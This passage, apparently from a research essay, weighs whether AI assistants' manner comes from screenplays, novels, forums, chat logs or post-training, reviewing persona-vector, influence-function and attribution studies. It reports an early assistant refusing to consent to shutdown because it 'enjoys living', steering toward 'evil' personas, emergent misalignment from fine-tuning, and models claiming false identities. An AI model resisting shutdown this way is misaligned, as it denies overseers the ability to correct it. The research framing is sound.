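Some of an assistant's most recognisable habits resemble neither screen dialogue nor ordinary talk. In an example printed by Marks and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used headings, bold labels and bullet points to answer a question about sugar cravings. The layout and length of such answers are closer to a textbook than to any character's speech, though they could also come from post-training. Emotional restraint is a less certain case. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026), models that discussed how to classify pieces of text showed none of the sarcasm and complaint that people bring to the same task. Screen dialogue is more emotional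 than ordinary talk, so one would expect a model that had learned its manners from films to show more emotion than people do. But this was a single narrow task, and people at work tend to be politer than characters in sitcoms.

### An assistant that chuckles

Marks and colleagues mention that assistants sometimes describe themselves as "laughing" or "chuckling" when a user tells a joke. An assistant can't laugh, so it must have learned the expression from text about people. The habit looks like a promising clue because screenplays are full of directions to actors.

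Suppose Daniel finds Ruth's account of the pop funny. A screenplay might put "(chuckling)" under his name. Subtitles for deaf viewers might have "[chuckles]", and an oral historian's transcript "[laughter]". A novelist might write "said Daniel, chuckling". In role-play on a forum, where people write as invented characters, Daniel's player might type `*chuckles*` before his reply. Someone who isn't playing a character might post "That made me chuckle."

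The way an assistant writes "chuckle" might distinguish these sources, although the word alone can't. Brackets point towards screenplays, subtitles or transcripts, and asterisks towards role-play. Third-person past tense would suggest a novel. "I'm chuckling at that" fits none of the fictional forms very well. It sounds most like an ordinary person typing a message, a source that a comparison of scripts with novels leaves out.

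Brackets also pointed to the source of "(kisses him)", the stage direction that Li and colleagues' chatbot almost certainly learned from television scripts. But a model can change the form of what it learns. A model that learned about chuckling from novels might describe it in the first person because the Assistant speaks in the first person.

### How much one habit is worth

A likelihood ratio gives the strength of a clue as a number. It is the probability of seeing the habit if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if another is true. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it:

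odds after = odds before × P(habit | scripts) / P(habit | prose fiction)

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an assistant whose manner came mainly from scripts would mention chuckling in 6% of its replies to jokes, and one whose manner came mainly from prose fiction would do so in 4%. If an assistant mentions chuckling in one such reply, the likelihood ratio is 6/4, or 1.5, in favour of scripts. If prose fiction seemed twice as likely as scripts beforehand, the odds of scripts to prose fiction move from 1:2 to 3:4, so prose fiction is still more likely.

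Now add forum role-play as a third explanation. It seemed unlikely at the start, but it would produce chuckling in 30% of replies.

| Main source of the manner | Probability before | Rate of chuckling | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 30% | 6% | 1.8% | 25% |
| Prose fiction | 60% | 4% | 2.4% | 33% |
| Forum role-play | 10% | 30% | 3.0% | 42% |

Each figure in the last column is that row's product divided by the sum of the products, 7.2%. Scripts are now less likely than before, because a source that hardly seemed worth considering predicts the chuckle much better. A comparison of only scripts and prose fiction would have counted the chuckle as support for scripts, because scripts predict it better than prose fiction does.

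The probabilities in the "before" column are base rates, and they can matter more than the habit. One might estimate them from the amount of each kind of text in a corpus. The Pile has 5.4 book tokens for every subtitle token. If all the books count as fiction, a ratio of 1.5 in favor of scripts still leaves prose fiction ahead by 3.6 to 1. Token counts are a crude guide to influence, so the calculation is worth repeating with several sets of base rates. A conclusion that holds for only one set depends more on the base rates than on the habit.

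A rare but distinctive habit can overcome an unfavourable base rate. Suppose a bracketed direction such as "(kisses him)" would appear in one reply in 1,000 if scripts were the main source and in one in 100,000 if prose fiction were. The ratio is 100, which turns odds of 1:2 in favour of scripts into 50:1. It would take twelve independent habits with a ratio of 1.5 to shift the odds as much. Chuckling, sighing and grinning probably aren't independent, because an assistant that has picked up one of them from role-play is likely to have picked up the others.

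The absence of a habit can be weighed in the same way, this time using Levshina's counts instead of invented ones. A thousand-word answer would contain nearly four instances of "er" at the rate in her recorded conversations. If they were scattered at random, the chance of finding none would be about 2% at that rate and about 99% at the rate in subtitles. An answer of that length without an "er" would therefore be more than 40 times as likely if its wording came from subtitles than if it came from raw conversation. The true ratio is smaller because real hesitations come in clusters. Textbooks have no "er" either, so the same answer doesn't favour subtitles over textbooks.

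Researchers should also choose the habits before looking at the assistant's replies. Someone who checks fifty habits and reports only the three that fit scripts best will have a persuasive list regardless of what the assistant learned from.

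## Ruling out chat logs and post-training as the source

An assistant's habit can resemble dialogue in scripts more than in novels and still come from neither. Chat logs, forum threads and the example conversations used in post-training all have labelled speakers, and in most of them one person wants help from another. They are therefore closer to an assistant's chats than any screenplay is, and assistants could have learned the same habits from any of them.

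### Conversations with earlier assistants

People have been pasting ChatGPT's answers into web pages since OpenAI released it in November 2022, and developers train later models on those pages. To predict a pasted chat, a model has to predict how an AI assistant greets a user, hedges and signs off, and few screenplays show this as directly.

*FineWeb*, Hugging Face's paper on building a large web corpus, measures how often seven words and phrases that ChatGPT favours appear in successive releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their frequency stayed roughly constant until spring 2023, then rose steeply. Two of them, "certainly!" and "as a large language model", sound like replies to a user, but "delve" and "rich tapestry" could just as easily come from an article.

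Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI-text detectors over 5.1 million pages from the same archive and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, so a developer who prefers well-known sites collects less AI text but still some. Both measures count product pages and articles along with conversations.

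Collections of actual chats are also easy to find. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses two of them to study how users respond to assistants. ShareChat has 129,584 conversations that users shared publicly, and WildChat-4.8M has ChatGPT conversations from users who agreed to be recorded. If WildChat-4.8M holds 4.8 million conversations, as its name suggests, and each includes just one answer of 1,000 tokens, it contains 4.8 billion tokens of assistant-written text, slightly more than film subtitles contribute to a 300-billion-token run on the Pile. A developer could add that text to a pretraining corpus, but the paper does not trace either collection to one.

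Text that only describes an assistant can affect how a model plays one. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Complaints about ChatGPT's manner could therefore help spread that manner to other models.

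### Assistants that give the wrong name

Some models introduce themselves as another company's product, which they can hardly have learned from films. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of 102 models with ordinary prompts such as "hi" and "What is your name?" in English and Chinese. More than a third claimed to be a different model at least once (the post gives the count as both 36 and 38). DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, at 77%. The rate for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 39%, and it answered "hi" by introducing itself as Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another.

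In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tried to provoke such errors by hiding the question inside stories, pictures and unrelated requests. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. Kimi K2.5's rate was 61%, but its successor's was 11%. They suggest that the newer version had stronger training about its identity, though they haven't confirmed this. Other developers have an obvious reason to stop their models from saying "I'm Claude", but much less reason to remove Claude's way of opening an answer, so a correct name is poor evidence that a model has inherited nothing else.

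A model that gives the wrong name for itself could have learned it from web pages or from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. The LessWrong post mentions Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found wrong names in seven of 27 models and attributed them to hallucination, because the models' outputs were too different for one to be a copy of another. That difference rules out a relabelled copy, but not shared training text, which was iFlytek's explanation after its Spark model appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it.

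### Dialogue that developers add to pretraining

Some developers deliberately include conversation in pretraining data, as with PLaMo 2's marked questions and answers. Others have models rewrite web pages for pretraining, and these collections can contain hundreds of billions of tokens. A page rewritten as questions and answers looks much like a chat.

Developers can also add such material in a separate phase between pretraining and post-training. Marks and colleagues recommend training on stories about AIs that behave admirably, and write that Anthropic has trained on material of this kind in a separate phase. A model trained this way may still be called a "base model", so its conversational habits are weak evidence of what it learned from scripts unless the developer has published what the phase included.

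### Forums and customer service

Forums have had labelled turns and people helping each other since long before ChatGPT. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a pretraining corpus that includes Reddit discussions. Its builders kept only the longest thread under each post, and replaced usernames with random strings so that a model could still tell the speakers apart. The resulting text has speaker labels, like a screenplay, and long exchanges in which people ask follow-up questions, admit mistakes and thank each other.

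Customer service is a plausible source of assistants' tone. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an opinion essay, complains that the Assistant "talks in customer service voice all the time." It argues that developers wanted a cheerful, helpful character who would never embarrass the company, and left the model to work out what sort of person behaves like that. It offers no counts. The best evidence for this source is still Vinyals and Le's small helpdesk chatbot, which learned a helper's manner from support chats.

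### How post-training could supply the manner

Post-training can teach an assistant a habit directly. If the people who write the example answers begin with a friendly acknowledgement, the model learns to begin that way. It can also learn to use numbered lists if raters prefer them, because training makes the answers they prefer more likely.

Developers can also specify a whole character. *Open Character Training* (2025) does this in three stages, for 11 personas and three small open models. The researchers first write a constitution, a document that describes the character. They then generate pairs of answers, one of which fits the character better, and train the model to prefer it. Finally, they train the model on generated text in which it reflects on its own character. An assistant made this way may be warm or sarcastic because someone wrote that into its constitution. But all three models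 had already been post-trained, so the method changes an existing Assistant and can't show how much of the original one came from pretraining.

### Comparing a base model with its assistant

The most direct check on post-training is to look for the habit in the base model. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had post-trained models answer 1,000 requests. For each token in the answers, they checked how highly the base model ranked it, given the answer up to that point. On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three.

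Lin and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly teaches style, and that the knowledge in an answer comes from pretraining. They call the effect of post-training superficial, which is fair with respect to knowledge. But the tokens that changed most included "Hello", "Thank", "Great", "sorry", "However", "Remember" and the "1" that begins a list, and users would recognise much of an assistant's manner in these. For claim (c), about character and voice, the study therefore supports post-training more than any pretraining source.

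The percentages also overstate how closely the base model would match the assistant if it wrote the answer itself, because it ranks each token given the assistant's answer up to that point. If the 77.7% applied independently to every token, the base model's first choices would reproduce the first ten tokens of an answer only about 8% of the time (0.777¹⁰). The real figure is probably lower, since the two models differ most at the beginning of an answer.

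Base models often repeat the user's question or invent further ones, but they do much better when given examples to follow. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) gave the base version of Llama 2, a Meta model, about nine example exchanges before each request, which raised its win rate against an OpenAI model sevenfold. Lin and colleagues used only three examples and a set of instructions to get base models to match or beat some post-trained models on the researchers' own test. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tried this method on an established test with more base models, including GPT-4's. It worked reasonably well but fell short of post-training.

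Base models therefore already have a good deal of conversational skill, which is some evidence that turn-taking, the subject of claim (a), comes from pretraining. These experiments can't show where the assistant's manner comes from, because the examples supply it. Lin and colleagues wrote examples that begin by affirming the user's question, go through a list of points and end with a friendly summary and some cautions.

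A better test of manner would leave the examples out. A researcher could give a base model Ruth's first line, "Can you fix it?", under the labels CUSTOMER and REPAIRER, and count how often the repairer answers with a question. The researcher could then try the same line under USER and ASSISTANT, in a forum thread and in a passage from a novel. The results would favour scripts if the base model already answered with a question about as often as the finished assistant does, and did so more often in the screenplay layout than in the others. But a base model might ask more questions in a screenplay because screenplays contain more of them, even if the Assistant didn't learn the habit there. Chat logs in the pretraining data could also produce the habit under the USER and ASSISTANT labels.

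### Base models from before and after ChatGPT

Older base models offer a way round the problem of chat logs. A model trained on the Pile has seen film subtitles but no conversations with ChatGPT. *Dated Data* (2024) gives dates for three corpora that developers have used widely:

| Corpus | Dates of its web pages | ChatGPT's answers possible? |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | April 2019 | No |
| The Pile | 2013 to 2020 | No |
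| RefinedWeb | 2008 to February 2023 | A few |

RefinedWeb is a poor choice for the "after" side of a comparison. Although it extends past ChatGPT's release, it ends before the phrases Hugging Face tracked began to climb. A base model trained on web pages from 2024 or later would make a much sharper contrast.

Newer models are also larger and better trained, so any difference might reflect general ability rather than chat logs. One way to allow for this is to measure the same habit in a human character. Let A be the rate of the habit under an AI assistant's label and H the rate under a human helper's, such as a librarian. The part of the change that is specific to AI assistants is then

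change due to text by or about AI ≈ (A_new − A_old) − (H_new − H_old)

In a hypothetical example, an old base model ends 3% of the AI's answers and 2% of the librarian's with an offer of further help, while a new one does so in 25% of the AI's and 4% of the librarian's. The rate rises by 22 percentage points for the AI and 2 for the librarian, so the estimate is 20 points. This result would point to chat logs or other text about assistants. If the old model instead ended the AI's answers this way nearly as often as the new one, logs of ChatGPT could not be the main source, and scripts would remain a candidate.

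Forums and books would remain candidates too, since each supplies more of the Pile than subtitles do. Conversational agents built before ChatGPT present the same problem. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes one whose two larger versions started from a model pretrained on Reddit discussions as well as the Pile. If the agent behaved like a current assistant, that would rule out ChatGPT's logs as the source, but not Reddit or subtitles. Removing the forum text while keeping the scripts would take a new training run.

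### An assistant built from pre-1931 text

A more drastic check is to build an assistant from a base model whose training text comes from before television. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The corpus can include novels, plays and printed interviews, but it should contain no television scripts, web forums or chat logs.

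The model's developers taught it to converse using requests and answers from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They avoided ready-made example chats, which would have brought in modern expectations of what an assistant should be like. The model then answered new prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and training made the preferred ones more likely. The average rating Claude gave the model for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. A last round of training used selected conversations between the model and Claude Opus 4.6.

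The result can hold a conversation, but it doesn't sound much like ChatGPT. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* compares it to "an educated gentleman of the high imperial era", well-read and full of bad ideas. That is one journalist's impression, though it fits the idea that old text influences the Assistant's voice. It is hard to tell whether the influence comes from the pretraining text or the etiquette manuals, since both date from the same period.

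The talkie model shows that a model can learn to take turns and play a helper without screen dialogue in its pretraining. If it had been unable to converse until someone added scripts, that would have been strong evidence for their importance. Ordinary models might still learn from scripts what talkie learned elsewhere. An unknown share of talkie's conversational ability also came from Claude, which judged its answers and talked with it. After the judging stage, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters was "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists of popular web articles. Some later text also leaked into the training data, and the larger model knows a little about the Second World War.

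Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin with the same design and amount of computation, but on current web pages. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the download page for the models, offers the twin as a base model for controlled comparisons. Giving both base models the same post-training would show how much of the manner depends on pretraining text. But the twin's text adds forums and chat logs as well as film dialogue, and has fewer scanning errors, so a difference between the two assistants would not be evidence for scripts in particular.

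### Selecting a manner that was already there

A defender of the claim can accept that post-training has a large effect and still hold that scripts supplied what it selected. There is a standard formula for preference training that limits how far a model moves from its starting point. In the ideal case, if r is the score of answer y to request x, and β sets the strength of the limit,

p_after(y | x) ∝ p_before(y | x) · exp(r / β)

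Training multiplies the probability that each answer already had. An answer with no probability beforehand gets none afterwards, however high its score.

In a choice between a numbered list and plain paragraphs, for example, the list's higher score might multiply its odds by e⁵, or about 148.

| Lists before training | Lists after training |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% |
| 2% | 75% |
| 10% | 94% |

The model in the middle row could already write lists before post-training, so it must have learned to do so earlier. Someone who saw only the rise from 2% to 75% between the two models might conclude that post-training had created the habit. The earlier talkie's listicles may also have come from existing ability, because old cookbooks and household manuals contain lists too, and Claude's judgments could have favoured whatever the model had learned from them.

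Studies of models' internal activations offer some support for selection. Marks and colleagues report that the activation direction associated with being an assistant also exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful human characters. They are less sure that post-training only selects from what a model learned in pretraining. They cite one experiment in which models struggled to learn codes that were rare in their pretraining text, but also another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

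The reply leaves the claim possible but gives no reason to prefer scripts, since forums, novels and old cookbooks can also supply habits for post-training to select. It is also strongest for habits that are rare in pretraining. In the table, raising the initial share of lists from 0.1% to 2% adds 62 percentage points to the final share, while raising it from 2% to 10% adds only 19. Polite greetings and clarifying questions are common in most kinds of dialogue, so a strong preference in post-training could produce much the same assistant whether or not the corpus included film scripts.

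## Tracing a persona inside a model and back to its training text

If post-training selects habits that a model already had, the base model should contain traces of them. Researchers have found such traces for several character traits. Identifying the training text that produced those traits is much harder, but the claim that scripts are a source of assistants' personas depends on it.

### How to extract a persona vector

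As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of activations that raises or lowers a trait when a researcher adds it. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted an existing method to base models, which don't reliably follow instructions. For the trait "evil", it works like this:

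1. The researchers pair two descriptions of a man called Alex, one malicious and one kind. After each description, the model continues an unfinished sentence, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside".
2. Another model scores each continuation from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence. The researchers discard continuations that score too low on either.
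3. They average the activations at one layer over the remaining evil continuations, do the same for the kind ones, and subtract the second average from the first.
4. They add a scaled copy of the result to the activations at that layer while the model continues new, neutral sentences, and check whether the continuations become more evil.

With h⁺ for activations from the evil continuations and h⁻ for those from the kind ones, the vector is

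v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

and the model's activations h during generation become

h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector, μ is the typical length of the activations at that layer, and c is the strength the researchers choose. The subtraction in step 3 cancels most of what the two sets have in common, such as Alex's name and the subject of lost wallets, and ideally leaves only the trait.

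### Early vectors and later training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the method to 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points during pretraining. They looked for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. The earliest working vectors came from a checkpoint 0.22% of the way through pretraining. The evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one had barely emerged by the end. The traits may form even earlier, because the method only works on a model that can already write coherent sentences.

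The first 12 billion tokens of a mixture with the Pile's proportions would contain about 180 million tokens of film subtitles and 1.5 billion tokens of books. OLMo-3's mixture is different, but the calculation shows that even 0.22% of pretraining can include a great many villains from both sources, so early formation doesn't favour either one.

Vectors from these early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) Moskvoretskii and colleagues then compared the three stages of OLMo-3's post-training:

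| Stage | Effect on steering |
|---|---|
| Training on example answers | Impolite vectors worked less well; the other three worked better |
| Training on preferences between answers | Evil and sycophantic vectors worked less well |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Little further change |

They conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it. That is a reasonable summary of how the model represents these four traits, but it describes the Assistant's manner less well. A model that can represent rudeness isn't necessarily rude, and users notice how strongly a trait is expressed. The first row of the table is the most relevant to claim (c), about character and voice, because the example answers are a likely reason why the chat model was hard to push into rudeness.

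The main results held for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with a different training mixture. Its earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, already produced working vectors. Humour was easier to induce in Apertus than in OLMo-3. However, evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens, most of the way through pretraining, had almost no effect on the chat version, so early vectors don't always work after post-training.

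### Vectors from dialogue and from narration

The same paper also makes a comparison directly relevant to scripts and prose. The researchers extracted the evil vector from OLMo-3 in two further ways. For dialogue, the model continued short everyday conversations that broke off just before Alex's next turn. For narration, it read a few example stories, then continued a neutral situation as a story. The researchers also made a combined vector from all three formats and tested each vector on every format. The table gives the average rise in the evil score, with the standard deviation in brackets. Without steering, the average scores were between 1.3 and 1.9.

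| Source of the vector | Effect on descriptions | Effect on dialogue | Effect on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 (26.5) | 21.5 (31.2) | 6.7 (22.7) |
| Dialogue | 8.8 (26.1) | 18.8 (29.3) | 3.7 (18.2) |
| Narration | 7.7 (21.8) | 25.5 (35.2) | 5.8 (19.9) |
| All three | 9.0 (24.9) | 20.1 (28.7) | 8.3 (25.7) |

The vector from narration moved dialogue by 25.5 points and the vector from dialogue moved it by 18.8, but this gap is not good evidence that narration has more influence on how characters talk. If the dialogue test, like the main test, used 20 prompts with ten continuations each, the standard error of the 6.7-point gap is about 3 points if all the answers are independent and about 10 if answers to the same prompt are nearly identical. The order also reversed when a different model did the judging, with scores of 47.8 for the vector from dialogue and 33.9 for the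 one from narration, and on Apertus, where the scores were 18.6 and 11.1.

A better-supported finding is that vectors from one format usually work in the others. Every effect in the table is statistically significant except the dialogue vector's effect on narration, a rise of 3.7 points that could be chance (p = 0.064). This suggests that the model has some representation of malice that it uses in both conversations and stories.

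The vectors differ considerably, though, with pairwise cosine similarities all below 0.5. Some of the difference may be noise, because only 14% of the dialogue pairs passed the filter, compared with 28% for narration and 72% for descriptions. Some may reflect different kinds of evil. Steering OLMo-3 with the dialogue vector produced more characters who justified harm by their ideals and very few sadists. On Apertus, however, the dialogue vector made sadism more common, so it did not produce a consistent type of villain across models.

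None of this shows which training text the representation came from. If one model had learned about cruelty entirely from novels and another entirely from screenplays, and both could write in either form, a researcher could probably extract a working vector from dialogue and from narration in both models. This is because the vector comes from text that the model writes during the experiment, in a format the researcher chooses. Moskvoretskii and colleagues even used artificial examples. They developed the dialogues with GPT-5.1 and drafted the stories with a version of Llama 3 modified to stop it refusing, then edited both by hand.

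If a vector from narration can change what a character says in dialogue, a trait that the model learned from novels can presumably appear in a chat, and one it learned from scripts can presumably appear in a story. This weakens the argument that, because a chat looks like a script, only script-like text could teach a model how to behave in one. The comparison of formats covered only evil, so it is unknown whether the same holds for asking questions or admitting doubt.

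### Which roles lie near the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to locate the Assistant among other characters. They had three chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from tutor to trickster. Each role answered 240 questions under five different instructions, which gave 1,200 answers. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, and did the same for the models' ordinary answers as the Assistant. The Assistant Axis is then

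a = mean(Assistant) − mean(all roles)

The table shows the roles whose activations were most and least similar to the Assistant's.

| Model | Most similar | Least similar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer | fool, zealot, poet, hoarder, narcissist |
| Qwen 3 32B | interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator | poet, leviathan, pirate, comedian, eldritch being |
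| Llama 3.3 70B | generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer | procrastinator, fool, hoarder, narcissist, zealot |

The roles similar to the Assistant are mostly rather dry jobs. When the researchers pushed a model slightly away from the Assistant, it became more likely to take on another identity. Qwen normally gave its own name even when told to be a debugger, but after steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years' experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

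As Marks and colleagues noted, base models also have a direction of this kind, which appears to represent helpful human characters. Lu and colleagues tested this by taking the axis from two chat models and adding it to the base versions of those models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and away from religious callings. Lu and colleagues infer that other associations, such as being an AI, arise in post-training.

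The axis does not show which kind of text a persona came from, because it would look the same whether a model learned what a consultant sounds like from a courtroom drama, a novel or a firm's website. Some of the findings could be read as evidence against film characters. Pirates and ghosts are far from the Assistant, and "dramatic" is among the traits at the far end of Qwen's axis. Conversations also drifted away from the Assistant when simulated users confided their emotional troubles, as film characters often do, whereas coding questions kept the models in place. But pirates and ghosts are as common in novels as in films, and lawyers, who often appear on television, lie near the Assistant's end along with researchers.

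The choice of roles also matters. Claude Sonnet 4 helped draw up the list, which contains types rather than named characters, and many are fantastical. The average role is therefore stranger than the average person in a screenplay. A list of characters from hospital dramas might produce an axis with very different ends. One could test the claim more directly by measuring how close particular film characters are to the Assistant, but the models may know those characters from reviews and plot summaries.

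When a model learns from new text, characters similar to the Assistant seem to have more influence on its persona. In *Story Imprinting*, the characters most like the Assistant influenced it most. If films shape the persona at all, a patient doctor in a minor film may therefore shape it more than a famous villain.

### Searching for the same words

The simplest way to look for the source of an answer is to search the training text for the answer's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for models with public training data. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the tool finds the longest passage starting at each word of the answer that also appears verbatim in the training text. It then drops any match that lies inside a longer one. In an answer about Celine Dion, the matches include "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and "Her career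 took off when she won the 1988".

Such matches are useful for facts and memorised passages, but a manner of speaking doesn't depend on particular words. Daniel could ask Ruth "When did it stop?" or "How long has it been silent?" Both questions show the same habit of finding out more before offering an answer, but they share only the word "it". Searching for the first would return films, novels, medical forums and car manuals, but the matches wouldn't show which one taught the model to ask. Searching for the second might return nothing, even if the model learned the habit from a thousand similar scenes.

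This problem can be measured in computer code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method at ranking the true source highly. Each new name broke the match, leaving short fragments that many documents shared. The wording of a conversational habit varies far more than that of a renamed program.

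### Influence functions

Influence functions don't need matching words. They estimate how a model's answer would change if its training text contained one more copy of a given document. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled the technique up to models with as many as 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. For a document z and an answer whose log-probability is f,

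influence of z on the answer = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

L(z) is the model's error on the document, and ∇L(z) shows how each parameter affects that error. H measures how sharply the average error over the training text curves as the parameters change, so H⁻¹ scales down changes that would worsen many other predictions. ∇f shows how each parameter affects the answer.

Suppose a model had only one parameter, with ∇L(z) = −2, H = 4 and ∇f = 3. The influence would be −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5, which is positive, so the document makes the answer more likely. The estimated effect of one extra copy is the influence divided by the number of training documents, which is tiny. For a real model, H is far too large to calculate, so Grosse and colleagues used an approximation.

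They applied the method to several answers from an early version of Anthropic's Assistant. One was a reply to a user who says that an experiment is over and asks the Assistant to consent to being shut down. The Assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning. For the largest model, the most influential text shown is a passage from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which the computer Hal says that it enjoys working with people and asks why the crew can't stay. The next is a story about a man dying of thirst in the desert, who comes face to face with a snake and drinks wiper fluid from a bottle in his pocket. The scene has no AI and hardly any speech.

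A separate search, limited to documents that shared vocabulary with the exchange, ranked a very different text first. In it, someone with chronic illnesses describes a bad day as an argument among Body, Brain, Bowels, Depression and Anxiety, with a speaker label before most turns. The text is formatted much like a screenplay but seems to be a personal essay.

Smaller models gave much cruder results. For one with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts for the same answer were about Anglican bishops and Israeli coalition politics, and shared little with it beyond words such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest model, the influence came from documents with related themes. Grosse and colleagues found no near-copies of the Assistant's sentences in the training text, and inferred that the model imitated its sources at an abstract level.

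In two other exchanges the Assistant talked like a dangerous AI, once about making paperclips and once about its own goals. For both, the top texts for the largest model were almost all articles about the risks of powerful AI. An assistant can evidently pick up a character from articles that discuss that kind of character, even if they contain no dialogue.

These examples include narrated fiction, labelled talk and articles, but no film script, which slightly weakens the claim about scripts. Hal shows how easily a reader could guess the wrong source, since someone who recognised him in the Assistant's answer would probably think of the film. But there are too few excerpts to rank formats by influence, because influence was spread over many documents and the researchers searched only part of the corpus. In the corpus that Anthropic described in 2021, books outweighed film subtitles by roughly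 33 to one. If this corpus was similar, a novel would probably come first even if scripts had several times as much influence per token.

Influence functions also estimate only small changes around a finished model and may miss the larger reorganisations that happen during training. Grosse and colleagues took answers from a post-trained model but calculated influence only on pretrained models, so the sample conversations that shaped the Assistant could not appear among the results. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. One fundamental reason they give is that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

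Even so, a study of this kind could address scripts more directly than the shutdown example does. Researchers could measure how each document changes the odds that Daniel asks "When did it stop?" instead of listing possible faults. Comparing two replies to the same remark would remove much of the influence of text that is only about radios. Researchers could then report the effect of screenplays, subtitles, transcripts, novels and forums, both in total for each format and per token.

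### From features to web pages

Another approach starts with features, which are directions in a model's activations that each respond to one recognisable thing. In a small example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude Haiku 3.5 was told that it was a preschool student. It replied that the square root of 27 was a problem for grown-ups and suggested playing with blocks. The researchers found some features that respond to examples of a child speaking and others that respond to the Assistant playing a role on request. So a childlike answer may draw both on text in which children talk and on text in which an assistant pretends. Anthropic calls this result preliminary, and the study did not trace the features to training documents.

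In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) linked persona features to documents. They began with features that could make four open models give harmful answers. One of these features represented an assistant that a user has talked into being "evil". They then ran a million web pages through the models and ranked the pages by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. The top pages contained villains, domination and mockery. Most were blogs, opinion posts and descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites.

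However, Vetter and colleagues sorted their pages by topic, not format, and took them all from a general web crawl, so they did not compare film subtitles or books separately. A high ranking also shows only that a model detects a trait in a page, which it would also do if the page had been written after its training ended.

They next fine-tuned models on documents chosen this way. Models trained on cleaned-up web documents, each paired with a suitable request, gave harmful answers at most 4.6% of the time, and about a third of all answers from the model with that highest rate were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new requests and answers inspired by the same documents, training on these pairs produced harmful answers up to 10.4% of the time, with far fewer incoherent answers. Fine-tuning the same model on pairs inspired by random documents gave a rate of 4.0%. The documents' content therefore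 mattered, but it changed the Assistant much more once a model had rewritten it as an exchange with an assistant.

Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the question-and-answer form or the machine-written wording made the difference. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the Assistant rather than create a new one. If so, the text that teaches a model a persona could have an entirely different format from the text that attaches it to the Assistant. A more direct test would be to add documents to pretraining or remove them, but this was beyond their computing budget.

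## Testing the claim by controlled training

The surest way to find out whether a kind of text shapes the Assistant is to train a model on it and see what changes. Nobody appears to have published a test that compares training on the same conversations written as scripts and as prose. The closest study is *Story Imprinting*, which fine-tuned models on thousands of machine-written stories about people and then checked whether the Assistant had picked up the characters' habits.

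### Stories built around a dialogue

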